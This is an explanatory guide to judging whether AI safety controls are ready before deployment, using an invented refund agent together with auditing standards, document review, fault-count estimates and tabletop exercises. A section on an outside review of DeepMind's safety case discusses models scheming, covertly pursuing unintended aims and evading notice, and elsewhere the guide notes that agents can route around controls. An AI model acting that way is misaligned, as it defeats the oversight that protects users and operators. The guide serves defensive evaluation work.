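# How to evaluate whether AI safety controls are ready before deployment

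## What does it mean for an AI safety control to be ready?

An AI safety control is a technical or organisational measure to prevent, detect, stop or limit harm from an AI system. Examples include content filters, spending limits, human approval steps, activity logs, alarms and shutdown procedures. Before an AI system goes live, the organisation that builds it (the developer) or puts it to use (the deployer) has to judge whether it can rely on those controls. The assessor is the person, team or AI system that evaluates them.

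Much of the difficulty comes from AI agents. An agent is software built around an AI model that works towards a goal over many steps, calling other programs (its tools). Unlike most conventional programs, an agent can change its own approach partway through a task. Lu (2026) explains in *Safe AI Evaluation* that within a single run, an agent may plan again, try a different tool, pass work to another agent or find an unexpected route to the goal. A control on an agent therefore has to hold against repeated attempts, and some controls failed to do so in the incidents of 2026.

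The vocabulary for judging controls comes from auditing. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, publishes the rules for controls inside those agencies in *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), known as the "Green Book". In the Green Book, controls consist of policies, which state what management expects, and procedures, which are the actions that carry out the policies. An aim such as "accountability" is not yet a control. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026), a paper on AI agents, distinguishes the aim from the mechanism that serves it, such as an approval gate, and from the evidence that the mechanism exists, ran and had an effect. A company can have a written aim without having the mechanism or the evidence.

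### A refund agent and its four controls

Suppose a retailer is about to deploy an AI agent that reads customer emails and issues refunds. The retailer is invented and its set-up is deliberately plain:

- Refunds above $200 wait for human approval.
- The agent may use only the tools on a fixed list.
- The system records every input, action and approval.
- An on-call employee can stop the agent.

The approval step and the tool list prevent harm because both act before any money moves. The stop control lets the on-call employee end harm that has already begun. Recording also counts as a control, even though it neither prevents nor stops harm, because without records nobody could work out later why a customer received $180 for an $18 kettle.

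None of the four controls detects trouble by itself. The retailer may well need one that does, such as an alert to a supervisor when the refunds in a single hour pass some total. GAO advises a mix of preventive and detective controls, with prevention first where possible, because chasing a wrong payment usually costs more than blocking it and the money may never come back. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), which contains a checklist for organisations, recommends sorting an agent's decisions into those that a person reviews beforehand, those that a person reviews afterwards and those that the agent takes alone. The retailer has decided what happens to refunds above $200, but not whether anyone will review the smaller ones.

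### Ready for what?

As a working definition, a control is ready when evidence supports relying on it for a named use, version and configuration. The definition specifies all three because AI systems change often. If the retailer swaps the underlying model, adds a tool that issues store credit or opens the agent to business customers, the existing evidence applies to a different setup. Lu calls for reassessing controls when the model, tools or environment change. *AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for putting agents into use, makes release depend on evidence that the actual configuration passed, with a record of versions, coverage, failures and remaining uncertainty. Morgan (2026) proposes tying model version, datasets, policy settings and evaluation results into one versioned bundle so that nobody can change one of them unnoticed, though the proposal is conceptual and includes no empirical test.

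Missing evidence counts against a control's readiness. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (Bousetouane, 2026) applies this rule to whole agents, whose release stays blocked until every required area has sufficient evidence. "Not ready" therefore describes both a control with a known fault and one that may work but that nobody has examined.

Readiness is different from the model's capability, though people often confuse the two. Bousetouane defines capability as what an agent can do under test, and readiness as whether an organisation can deploy it safely, lawfully and accountably within a defined scope. An agent may read refund emails almost without error but have a stop control that does nothing. An agent that misreads every third email isn't ready either, however good its paperwork is. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, find a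 similar confusion in the Technology Readiness Levels that the US military uses, a scale from 1 (basic principles observed) to 9 (system proven in operation). An AI component can reach level 7, a prototype shown in an operational environment, and then fail on inputs unlike its training data. They write about combat systems, but a retailer's agent can also fail this way after one good demonstration.

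A control does not have to be as clever as the model it restrains. A network rule can cut an agent off from the public internet without analysing the agent's plan. Lu argues more generally that checking one specific safety condition can be easier than solving the original task. The retailer's approval rule, for example, compares a number with 200 and does not have to assess whether the customer deserves the money. Lu concedes that this advantage does not extend to every safety property. A control that had to decide whether the agent's reply misleads a customer would need judgement.

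A working control does not make the whole system safe. The approval step can work flawlessly while the agent sends one customer's home address to another, because approval was never meant to prevent that. According to Lu, a successful check confirms only the conditions that someone checked. Even a full set of good controls does not bring certainty. GAO requires the parts of a control system to operate together as well as separately, but still promises only "reasonable, not absolute, assurance", because people make mistakes, collude and override the rules.

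There is a case for judging readiness at the level of the whole agent, as Bousetouane does. His index scores an agent from 0 to 100 on observed behaviour, on the quality of the instructions and information it works with, on compliance evidence and on governance, and combines the scores as a weighted geometric mean. With equal weights that means multiplying the four scores and taking the fourth root. Scores of 95, 90, 90 and 30 then give about 69, where an ordinary average would give 76. The weak score pulls harder, yet a reader who sees only the 69 cannot tell that one area scored 30. Bousetouane therefore adds "hard blocks": a critical fault, such as a breach of the tool rules, caps the final score below the release threshold whatever the mean. That the index needs such a cap seems a good reason to judge controls one by one before adding anything up. (Bousetouane is affiliated with ProofAgent.ai,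 whose software computes the index. He reports that the index separates riskier from safer configurations in healthcare and finance tests, a result that deserves an independent repeat.)

### Six claims about a control

When a team reports that "the approval step is in place", it could mean several things. Six of them are worth keeping apart, here with the approval step as the example:

1. **The control exists.** Someone has specified or built an approval step for refunds.
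2. **Its design is adequate.** If the step worked exactly as specified, it would meet its safety aim.
3. **The installed control matches the design.** The live system holds refunds above $200, through every tool that can pay one.
4. **It works when needed.** Real refunds above $200 do wait, including on the busiest day of the year.
5. **It leaves usable records.** A stranger could find out later who approved what, and on what information.
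6. **Its operators can use it.** The employees who approve refunds have the time, knowledge and authority to refuse one.

Official frameworks make some of the same distinctions. GAO's *Deficiencies in Design, Implementation, or Operating Effectiveness* separates design, implementation and operating effectiveness. The US standards agency NIST, in its *Risk Management Framework (RMF)*, has assessors determine whether security and privacy controls are correctly in place, operate as intended and produce the desired outcome. The list above has separate claims for records and operators because the evidence about records comes from the people who must read them, while the evidence about operators comes from the people on shift.

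**A control can exist and still be poorly designed.** The retailer's approval rule applies to each refund separately, so a customer who receives nine refunds of $190 collects $1,710 without an employee seeing any of them. If the rule was meant to keep a person in charge of large payouts, its design fails even though every part works as specified. The stop control could have a similar fault. Lu points out that stopping an agent may leave the programs it started, the work it delegated and the actions it scheduled still running. A stop button could therefore halt the agent while forty queued refunds still go out.

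**A good design may never reach the live system.** For example, an engineer might raise the refund limit to $2,000 during a test and forget to reset it. GAO gives the example of an agency that has a policy on cost estimates but fails to communicate it to the offices that must apply it. The gap between written policy and working software matters more than usual with AI agents. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) argues that policies for reviewing an AI system's decisions are not enough, and that technical means must restrict what the system can do. By that standard, instructing the agent to keep refunds small cannot replace a payment system that blocks an unapproved $201 refund.

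**A correctly installed control can still fail when it is needed.** The stop control may pass every check in March, then fail in June because the on-call account's password has expired. An approver facing 300 requests during a sale may tire and start approving them unread. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) notes that well-designed oversight by company boards and deployment committees can also fail under commercial or operational pressure, and calls for corroborating evidence from the technical systems.

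**A control can work and leave almost no record of what happened.** The system holds a $450 refund, an employee approves it, and the log entry reads "approved". The entry does not show who approved the refund, what the employee saw or which version of the agent requested it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes ordinary logs from audit records. It describes ordinary logs as helping developers during an incident, with no guarantee that they are complete or tamper-resistant. Audit records have a fixed structure that lets an outsider reconstruct what the system did and under whose authority. The retailer's promise to record "every input, action and approval" could describe either.

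**A control is not ready if the employee on duty cannot operate it, even if its records are excellent.** The engineer who built the stop control can use it in ten seconds, but the on-call employee at three in the morning may lack the access rights or hesitate because nobody settled who is allowed to halt refunds. Browne and Bailey make "human readiness" a separate criterion for this reason. They ask whether users understand the system's limits and whether there are clear rules for stepping in, and they warn that operators both over-trust and under-trust automation.

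According to GAO, a control cannot operate effectively unless its design and implementation were also effective, so showing that it operates effectively supports all three claims. But passing a few tests does not establish effective operation. A badly designed approval rule can still correctly hold a single $450 refund every time it is tested.

### Design effectiveness and operating effectiveness

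Financial auditors have long worked with a version of this problem, and their distinction is the most useful one to borrow. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for audits of US public companies. Its *AS 2201* covers audits of internal control over financial reporting, the checks that keep a company's accounts reliable, and has auditors test those controls in two respects.

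Testing design effectiveness means asking whether a control would meet its objective and effectively prevent or detect material errors or fraud if competent people with the necessary authority operated it as prescribed. A design is deficient when a necessary control is missing, or when the control would not meet its objective even if it ran as designed. The refund rule that never adds up repeated payments is deficient in the second way. "Design adequacy" applies the same idea to a safety objective.

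For PCAOB, testing operating effectiveness means finding out whether the control operates as designed and whether the person performing it has the authority and competence to do so. Including the operator makes sense for a control that a person carries out. Under GAO's Green Book, which stresses time, managers look at whether people or systems applied the control at the relevant times during a period, how consistently, and by what means. If substantially different controls were in use at different times, managers evaluate each separately. By the same logic, a retailer that substantially changes its approval system in the middle of a trial would evaluate the periods before and after the change separately.

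To test a control's design, the PCAOB ordinarily accepts a walkthrough that combines inquiry (asking staff questions), observation and inspection of documents. To test its operation, the PCAOB adds re-performance, in which the auditor independently carries out the control again. It ranks these procedures from least to most evidence ordinarily produced: inquiry, observation, inspection of documents, re-performance. Inquiry alone is never enough. An assurance from the head of customer service that large refunds always wait for approval therefore ranks lowest, while submitting a $250 refund and watching what happens ranks near the top. Riskier controls call for more evidence, and concluding that a control is failing generally takes less evidence than concluding that it works.

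A control that has not yet run in service does not fit easily into this scheme. PCAOB holds that testing over a longer period gives more evidence than testing over a shorter one, and it lets auditors rely on a new control instead of the one it replaced only once the new one has been in effect long enough for them to assess it. Before launch, the refund agent's controls have not been in effect at all. The retailer should test them in a staging environment, a copy of the live system without real customers, but those tests give evidence only about how the controls operate under test conditions. They leave out tired approvers, expired passwords and the messages real customers write. For most new controls, the case before deployment therefore rests on their design, a check of the installation and a limited number of trials.

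After launch, some controls build up a track record faster than others. The approval step may run fifty times a day and have a history within weeks. If all goes well, nobody uses the stop control for a year, and by then the retailer knows hardly more about it than on the first day, unless someone has held drills.

The auditors' scheme needs some care when applied to AI safety controls. PCAOB does not require a control to operate without any deviation, which is reasonable where the danger is a material error in a year's accounts and other checks may catch it. For an agent whose single wrong action could do irreversible harm, even one deviation may be unacceptable. PCAOB's treatment of fraud is a closer parallel, because it says in the same standard that controls are usually more likely to miss fraud than honest error. Controls on an agent that keeps trying new routes can face a similar problem,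 even without any intent on the agent's part.

### Five methods

Five methods can provide evidence for the six claims. This grouping is provisional because auditors, security assessors and software testers each use some of these methods but call them by different names.

- **Artifact review** is the inspection of policies, designs, settings, code and test reports, which the assessor compares with each other and with the deployed system.
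- **Scenario walkthrough** is a guided, step-by-step discussion of how people and systems would respond to a specified event, such as a burst of wrong refunds on a holiday.
- **Reconstruction** is an attempt by someone who was not involved to establish from the records alone what happened in one case.
- **Negative test planning** means fixing in advance a list of tests in which the control must refuse, block, alert or stop, together with the expected results, the evidence to collect and the rules for passing.
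- **Persona review** examines a control from the viewpoint of specified people who use it, depend on it or might misuse the system, from the on-call employee to a customer who wants money that the retailer does not owe.

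## What can a review of documents and settings establish?

Artifact review usually takes the least work of the five methods because most of the material already exists. The assessor looks for inconsistencies between items and for anything missing. NIST's guide to assessing security controls, SP 800-53A, calls a similar activity "examine".

### From a safety aim to a live setting

The assessor begins by listing the documents and settings to be reviewed, with a version and a date for each. For the refund agent, the list would include the refund policy, the design document, the agent's written instructions, the payment system's configuration, the tool list, the access rights for the stop control, the on-call rota, the log format and any test reports. Making the list sometimes exposes a fault. For example, if nobody can produce a description of the stop control, the assessor can't judge its design.

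The assessor then traces each safety aim to the control that serves it, the person who owns that control, and the setting that makes it work. The owner is responsible for the control and has the authority to change it. If an aim has no control, or a control has no owner, the assessor records a gap.

After that comes the comparison with the live system. The assessor should read each value from the running system, because a file in the code repository may be out of date or another setting may override it. For the refund agent, the worksheet might look like this (the entries are invented):

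| Safety aim | Control | Owner | In the documents | In the live system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person decides on large refunds | Approval step | Head of customer service | Limit of $200 | Limit of $2,000 |
| The agent uses only the tools it needs | Tool list | Platform engineer | Four tools | Five tools, one of which issues store credit |
| Someone can establish later what happened | Activity records | Nobody named | Every input, action and approval | Inputs and actions in full, approvals only as the word "approved" |
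| A person can halt the agent | Stop control | Operations manager | All five on-call employees can use it | Three of the five have access rights |

The $200 approval limit in the policy contradicts the $2,000 limit in the agent's settings, but the assessor should not assume that the policy is correct. The finance department may have agreed to $2,000 and forgotten to update the policy. In perhaps ten minutes, though, the assessor has found that the statement that refunds above $200 wait for approval is false, and that until someone settles the matter, the agent can pay out $1,900 without any employee seeing it.

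The fault in the stop control is harder to spot. The rota and the list of access rights are both accurate, and only a reader who compares them will notice that two people on the rota lack the access rights to use the stop control. Most of the review consists of comparisons like this. For each finding, the assessor records the artifact, its version, the time of reading and the person who must resolve the finding. The time matters because an engineer can change a setting an hour later.

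A review can also reveal some design faults. For example, an assessor can tell from the wording of the approval rule, without running any tests, that it never adds up repeated refunds.

### Where documents tend to go wrong

Vendors that want a router or firewall certified under the Common Criteria, an international standard for the security of IT products, must write down their security claims. An accredited laboratory then tests the product against those claims and checks that the vendor's documents match the product. *SoK* (Patel, 2026) sorts the recurring problems in these evaluations into nine classes, using public records and first-hand experience in a testing laboratory. Several of these classes readily apply to the controls on an AI agent.

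A review of documents and settings can reveal stale claims. Vendors copy the claims document from an earlier product, or write it from a specification sheet, and nobody checks it against the version that ships. Patel describes a document that lists twelve encryption options for a device that offers nine. A retailer that adapts last year's chatbot paperwork for its refund agent could easily claim to have a filter that nobody has installed.

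The boundary of a review can also be wrong. If the vendor sets it too narrowly, the certificate leaves out parts that customers rely on. If the vendor assigns a function such as login checks to "the environment", a claim becomes an assumption that nobody tests. Patel suggests setting the boundary by asking whether the team can produce evidence for everything inside it. In the retailer's case, if a safety document stated that the email platform verifies customers' identities, the assessor would want to know who had checked that it does.

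Version evidence often fails because a document gives a version number that nobody can connect to the software delivered for testing. An AI agent's test report on "refund agent 2.3" has the same weakness if it does not identify the model, instructions and tool list that made up version 2.3.

Patel found that evaluators who follow a vendor's setup guide sometimes cannot reach the certified configuration, because the guide omits steps or uses old menu names. Some settings disappear when the device restarts. Even a correct configuration drifts afterwards, for example when an administrator changes a setting to investigate a problem and never changes it back. Patel proposes a status command that shows whether the product is still in its certified configuration. Similarly, the retailer could build a page that shows the current refund limit, model version and tool list.

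Patel gives no frequencies, so the classes show what to look for but not how often to expect it. The first-hand part comes from one evaluator at one laboratory between 2019 and 2021, and it concerns network and server products. The evaluator finds the three missing encryption options by connecting to the device and watching what it offers, and nobody could have found them by reading the claims document more carefully.

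### An outside review of a safety case

The retailer's assessor can look at the live system, but outsiders judging a large AI developer usually have only what the developer publishes. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) shows how much they can learn from that material. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind published one in 2025 about scheming, which here means a model covertly pursuing aims its developer did not intend.

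DeepMind argues that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it understood its own situation and was as good as the most skilled humans at acting unnoticed. According to DeepMind's tests on substitute tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities. The argument is mostly about what the model cannot do, but it also relies on human oversight, so part of it is a claim about controls.

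Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the safety case for three months, roughly four person-months in all. They first read it separately and wrote down their doubts, to avoid influencing one another. Then, as a group, they examined its scope, purpose and logic, built their own model of the system, and identified ways an internally deployed model could cause severe harm. They then weighed the cited evidence and wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the safety case fails.

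Many of the findings concern things DeepMind had left undefined. The published case does not define "severe harm", so the reviewers had to choose their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion from a single incident. "Internal deployment" could mean deployment within DeepMind or across all of Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees. The reviewers couldn't tell whether "the model" included its tools and memory, or whether DeepMind had used the case when deciding to deploy Gemini 2.5 Pro. They found no structured list of hazards with causes and severity ratings, no targets for reducing risk and no estimate of the remaining risk.

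The reviewers also checked whether the evidence matched its label. DeepMind claims that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, and labels its support for this "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph of analogy. They cited two incidents as evidence against the claim, neither of which required stealth. In 2024, one faulty CrowdStrike update crashed 8.5 million Windows systems. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a faulty software deployment sent over four million orders into the market within 45 minutes.

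These counterexamples are good but not decisive. Knight Capital's loss falls below the reviewers' threshold of $1 billion. Both counterexamples were accidents, so a defender of DeepMind could reply that the safety case is about deliberate sabotage. That reply is weaker against the safety case's main claim, that the model could not cause severe harm even if misaligned, because the claim does not mention scheming.

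The reviewers separated what DeepMind's tests measured from what DeepMind concluded. They judged that the tests moderately support the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not reliably show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weakly support the stronger claim that the model lacks such stealth in actual use. An assessor can make the same distinction when reading any test report.

The six reviewers had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified its main claim beforehand and could comment on a draft. A risk analysis they report as missing may therefore exist inside the company. They ran no new tests on the model, and they applied the standard for a deployment decision to a document that may have been research. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge these limits and recommend that developers who must keep evidence confidential at least state that it exists and explain its role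 in the argument.

Perhaps the most useful result for anyone planning a review is that the problems surfaced quickly. In their separate first readings, the team members had together found many of the doubts that the structured work later developed, and the more experienced readers spotted more of them. The reviewers write that, with closer contact, they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing analyses before spending more time. When the team reread its early notes at the end, it also found several points that the structured work had dropped, including that the case treats scheming ability as all or nothing.

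### Scoring what companies publish

The same kind of review can cover a whole industry if reviewers fix their questions in advance. SaferAI scored the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies, which are their published policies for finding, assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, first posted December 2025) reports the results. SaferAI also has a co-author on the DeepMind review.

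The team scored each company's framework on 65 weighted criteria in four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. Each criterion was scored at 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%, where 0 means the framework does not mention it and 50 means the framework covers it moderately well but with important gaps. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". Two researchers assigned the initial scores and two more checked every one. The team published the quotation and reasoning behind each of the 780 scores, so readers can dispute them individually.

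Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%, followed by G42 (24%), Meta (21%) and Google DeepMind (20%). Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best-scoring commitment on every criterion from its competitors would reach 54%. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they are willing to accept, and seven scored zero on internal audit.

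A score of 18% measures how much of a demanding list a company has promised in writing, not how much of it the company carries out or how often its controls work. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this difference. A company may do more or less than it publishes. For example, xAI released its model Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework promised to share evaluation results. The scoring also rewards having a process, regardless of its quality, so a company can earn marks for defining a danger threshold that is far too high to catch anything.

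The ranking also depends on which material is assessed. Meta scores slightly higher than Google DeepMind here, but another rating project, AI Lab Watch, gave DeepMind 20% and Meta 5% because it also counts things like published safety research. SaferAI discloses that it helped write the framework of G42, which came third. Anthropic's score is for a May 2025 version of its framework that the company has since replaced.

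A low score is still informative about the text itself. If a framework qualifies every commitment with "may" or "as appropriate", nobody outside the company can show that it broke a promise. The document is then close to useless as evidence of readiness, whatever the company does internally.

### How many faults did the reviewers miss?

A review produces a list of faults, and the obvious worry is the faults that aren't on it. There is a simple way to estimate their number if two reviewers work separately. Suppose one finds 12 faults, the other finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists. Together they know of 16 different faults (12 + 10 − 6). The second reviewer found 6 of the first reviewer's 12, which is half. If the second reviewer also found half of all the faults there are, and that half is 10, then the total is 20:

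estimated total = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Four faults would then remain undiscovered. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and count how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

The formula works even if the reviewers differ in skill, but it relies on the strong assumptions that they work independently and that all faults are equally easy to find. Reviewers are independent if one finding a fault does not change the other's chance of finding it. The estimate will be too low if they compare notes, because their lists will overlap too much, and too high if they divide the work, because their lists will overlap too little.

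That second assumption is rarely true, and when it is false the estimate can be much too low. For example, a system might have 30 faults, of which 10 are obvious (each reviewer has a 90% chance of finding any one of them) and 20 are obscure (a 10% chance). Each reviewer will find about 11 faults, and about 8.3 will be on both lists. The estimated total is 11 × 11 / 8.3, or about 15. The reviewers have found about 14 faults between them, so they conclude that one is left, when there are 16.

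*Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) examined this problem by simulating 1,000 inspections of a document with 30 defects under each of 48 conditions. When all defects were easy to find and both inspectors were good, the median error was close to zero. With a mix of defects much like the one above, the median estimate was less than half the true number. Estimates were also far too low when the inspectors rarely found the same defects.

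They compared six methods and recommend a version by the statistician Chapman, which adds one to each count and subtracts one at the end. In the example, it gives (13 × 11 / 7) − 1, or about 19.4. Unlike the simple formula, it gives an answer even when the two lists have nothing in common.

El-Emam and Laitenberger still consider the estimate useful for deciding whether to inspect a document again, because that decision depends only on whether the inspectors have found more than some minimum share of the defects. They used minimums of 57%, the average for inspections in an earlier literature review, and 70%. The two reviewers in the example found 16 of an estimated 20 defects, or 80%, so they would pass both. This test seems too lenient for safety controls, because it gives a typing error in the log format the same weight as a refund limit that is ten times too high.

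Results from real inspections are less encouraging. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) used data from NASA software professionals who had searched requirements documents whose defects the researchers already knew. With fewer than four inspectors, no method was accurate enough, and the estimates tended to be too low. With four or more, the methods that allow for some defects being harder to find than others had a median error of 5 to 16%. Neither study examined controls on AI systems, whose faults may be harder or easier to find.

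Because the errors in both studies are mostly underestimates, it seems safest to rely on the two-reviewer estimate only when it points to many undiscovered faults, which is a good reason to keep reading. If it points to very few, the reviewers may share the same blind spots, which is likely when they have had the same training or are copies of the same AI model. A team can also plant known faults in the documents and count how many a reviewer finds. Briand and colleagues recount an objection to this too, that planted faults tend to be easier to find than natural ones, so a reviewer who catches all of them may still miss real ones.

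### Which claims a review can settle

A single contradiction is enough to show that a control is not ready. If the live limit is $2,000 and the policy requires $200, the control is not ready until someone fixes the setting or the policy, regardless of other evidence. Artifact review is therefore a sensible way to find bad controls before spending money on testing them.

Agreement among the documents establishes much less. It supports the claims that the control exists and that its design is adequate. Reading the live settings adds some support for the claim that the control was installed as designed. For claims about records and operators, a review can do little more than find faults. An assessor can see that the log format has no field for the approver's name, or that the rota puts one person in charge of 300 approvals a day. But even if the format has every necessary field, the logs themselves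 may be incomplete.

A review cannot show that the control works. If the artifacts include a good test report, the evidence comes from the test, and the reviewer has only checked that the report is sound and applies to the current version. Suppose the retailer corrects its limit, so that the policy, the configuration and the live system all set it at $200. The payment system might still pay a refund automatically whenever the approval service takes longer than thirty seconds to respond. If no engineer documented that behaviour, the reviewers would find every document in order, but the agent could still pay a $450 refund without approval when heavy traffic slows the approval service.

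## What can walking through a scenario establish?

A scenario walkthrough can reveal facts about a control that were never documented because only a few people know them. A facilitator asks the people involved what happens at each step of the scenario. For example, the engineer who wrote the retailer's payment code knows that the system pays a refund whenever the approval service takes longer than thirty seconds, and she would probably say so if asked.

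### Tracing, discussing and performing

A team that says it has "walked through" its shutdown procedure may have done any of three things.

Walking through a scenario may mean tracing one ordinary transaction from start to finish, which is roughly what auditors tend to mean by it. For the refund agent, the assessor would follow a single $250 refund from the customer's email to the bank and ask at every step to see the screen, the setting and the record. Tracing suits controls that operate every day, such as the approval step, and the assessor could well hear about the thirty-second rule this way. Tracing gives little information about the stop control, because an ordinary refund never involves it.

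The team may instead have talked through an emergency. NIST's *Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities* (Grance, Nolan and colleagues, 2006) calls this a tabletop exercise. People with roles in a plan meet in a room, a facilitator presents an emergency, and they discuss what each of them would do, without touching any equipment.

The team may instead have performed the response. In a functional exercise, staff carry out their duties in a simulated environment for several hours to several days. *Exercise Descriptions*, from the US emergency management agency FEMA, groups functional exercises with drills, which usually check one function in one organisation. Both involve actually reacting to the event.

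Grance and colleagues use "test" only for measuring systems and their components against numerical criteria. Asking the on-call employee how she would stop the agent is therefore a tabletop exercise. Calling her at night and watching her stop it on a copy of the system is a functional exercise, and measuring how many seconds the agent takes to halt after her command is a test. The boundaries aren't entirely clear, since one of their examples of a test is timing a call tree, in which each employee phones the next.

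Among the five methods, "scenario walkthrough" refers only to the discussion. It takes few resources and can happen before the staging environment exists.

### Preparing and running the discussion

The assessor first chooses an event in which the control would have to work. A malfunction, rather than an attack, is a reasonable place to start. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026), a set of slides from the technology investor In-Q-Tel, reports that 95% of 169 publicly reported AI incidents between 1988 and 2021 involved no attacker. Those incidents predate today's agents, so the share may have changed, but a team that has rehearsed only attacks has probably prepared for the rarer case.

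The assessor then specifies the starting conditions: the day and hour, who is on shift, which version of the agent is running and which alerts exist. Participants tend to fill any gaps with convenient assumptions, such as that an engineer happened to be in the office. The description should still be short. Grance and colleagues warn that people given a long, detailed scenario often spend the session picking it apart.

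The participants should be the people who hold the roles in the plan. Grance and colleagues suggest separate sessions for senior and operational staff, because their responsibilities differ, followed by a combined session to check coordination. A facilitator leads the discussion while a second person, the data collector, records what happens against criteria the team set beforehand. Grance and colleagues expect a session to last two to eight hours and planning to start at least a month ahead. That is a lot of time for a retailer with one agent, though shorter formats exist.

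During the session, the facilitator reveals the event in stages through prepared messages called injects. In a functional exercise, each inject has a set time, sender, recipient and wording. Grance and colleagues give the example of a message that the vehicle carrying the backup tapes is stuck in traffic and will arrive three hours late. Injects also work in a discussion, and they stop participants from planning the whole response with information they would not yet have.

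At each stage, the facilitator asks who knows about the problem, who decides what to do, with what authority, and by when. If someone gives a vague answer such as "we would check the policy", *Test your scenario* (2026), a guide from the Australian government's National AI Centre, has the facilitator ask which policy, who owns it and where it is recorded. The data collector notes each gap as it comes up, and every gap should have an owner and a date before the meeting ends.

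### Deciding beforehand what counts as failure

Discussions of this kind easily end with everyone agreeing that it went quite well. A recent proposal from software testing offers a way to prevent that. Xue, Wang and Wang (2026), in *JTA*, describe a "scenario contract", a specification that fixes in advance what a scenario must contain for its result to mean anything. They wrote it for tests of safety-critical software such as flight control, so using it for a discussion is an adaptation. Their contract has eight parts, which for the refund agent might look like this:

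| Part | Refund agent at night |
|---|---|
| Objective | Check that the person on call can halt wrong refunds |
| Preconditions | Saturday, 2 a.m., one employee on call, current version of the agent |
| Stimulus | The agent starts refunding $190 to customers who never asked for money |
| Minimum evidence | Written authority to halt refunds, access rights, working phone numbers, a time for each decision |
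| Verdict rules | Fail if the halt would come more than 15 minutes after the first warning |
| Fault sources to tell apart | No warning, no authority, no access, or a stop control that leaves queued refunds running |
| Criticality | High, because the money may not come back |
| Thresholds | The least acceptable ability to create the event, see what happened and identify the cause |

The evidence and the verdict rules let the team check what participants say. A participant who says "I would ring the manager" has to give a phone number, which someone can dial. Because the team set the fifteen-minute limit before the meeting, it can't decide afterwards that three hours was fast enough.

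If refunds continue after an attempted stop, the cause could be a missing access right or a badly built stop control. These faults need different repairs, and a team that can't tell them apart may repair the wrong one.

The thresholds in the last row are minimums that the team sets in advance for three abilities. Xue and colleagues also give a way to score each ability, so that the team can compare the score with the minimum. The system's score is the share of required items that it provides. If judging the stop control requires five log entries and the system records three of them, the score for seeing what happened is 3/5, or 60%. Xue and colleagues rate 80% or more as high, 50 to 80% as medium, and less than 50% as low, but any score with a critical item missing is rated low. If one of the two missing entries is the time of the last refund paid, which the team would surely consider critical,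 the rating falls from medium to low. The test equipment gets its own rating for each ability, and the lower of the two ratings counts, because excellent logs don't help if the testers cannot bring about the event.

The worked example uses ArduPilot, open-source software for drones and other vehicles, and covers three emergencies: losing the pilot's radio signal, losing contact with the ground station, and bad estimates of the vehicle's own state. Every minimum was set at medium, and only the radio scenario reached it on all three abilities. Testers could reliably cut contact with the ground station, but they could not tell from the records whether a loss of contact was real or a fault in their test tools. With the bad-estimates scenario weighted at 1.5 and the others at 1, the weighted share of adequate scenarios is 1/3.5, or 28.6%.

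These ratings come from examining the code and the existing test tools; Xue and colleagues ran nothing. The contract is a sensible template, but they report no measured benefit from using it.

### The refund agent at two in the morning

Suppose the retailer holds its walkthrough a week after the artifact review. The review had found that two of the five people on the on-call rota lacked access rights to the stop control, and the retailer has since granted them. One of the two is in the room. (The event and the answers are invented.)

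The facilitator announces that it is 2 a.m. on Saturday and that the agent has begun to pay out $190 every thirty seconds. Nobody knows this is happening, because the approval step covers only refunds of $200 or more and the retailer never set up an alert on the hourly total.

At 2:40 the payment provider phones to ask about the unusual volume. By now the agent has paid 80 refunds, worth $15,200. The on-call employee says she would log in and stop the refunds, which her access rights let her do. When the facilitator asks whether she is allowed to, she checks her on-call instructions and finds that only the operations manager may halt payments to customers.

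She would therefore call the manager, but in the next inject he does not answer. The deputy on her contact list left the company in May. She says she would keep trying, and the manager says he usually looks at his phone at about half past six. The halt would then come almost four hours after the first warning, when the agent had already made 540 refunds worth $102,600, so the stop control fails under the contract.

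The facilitator then asks the engineer whether stopping the agent would also cancel the refunds already in the queue. The engineer thinks so but has never tried it. The data collector records this separately as an assumption that somebody must test.

It is also unclear what the retailer would do on Saturday morning with the agent switched off and the cause of the failure unknown. Brennen argues that every AI system needs a short-term containment plan before deployment, because finding the cause of a failure can take weeks. The retailer's plan would cover who handles refunds by hand and who may switch the agent back on.

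A careful reader could have found the conflict during the artifact review, but only by thinking to compare the rule about the operations manager in the on-call instructions with the design of a technical control. In the walkthrough, the conflict came up as soon as the employee tried to act.

### Exercises that governments have run or designed

The shorter format comes from Australia's National AI Centre, a government body that published three ready-made exercises in January 2026 for organisations that use AI or plan to. The scenarios involve a customer-service chatbot that starts giving misleading information, a recruitment tool that may discriminate, and an AI-drafted grant application that contains inaccurate citations. Each exercise takes three to five people an hour, with ten minutes for the briefing, ten for a first discussion, thirty for the injects and ten to agree on actions. Participants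 don't see the scenario beforehand. The facilitator opens by promising that nobody will be blamed, and the group finishes with no more than three priority issues and one to three actions.

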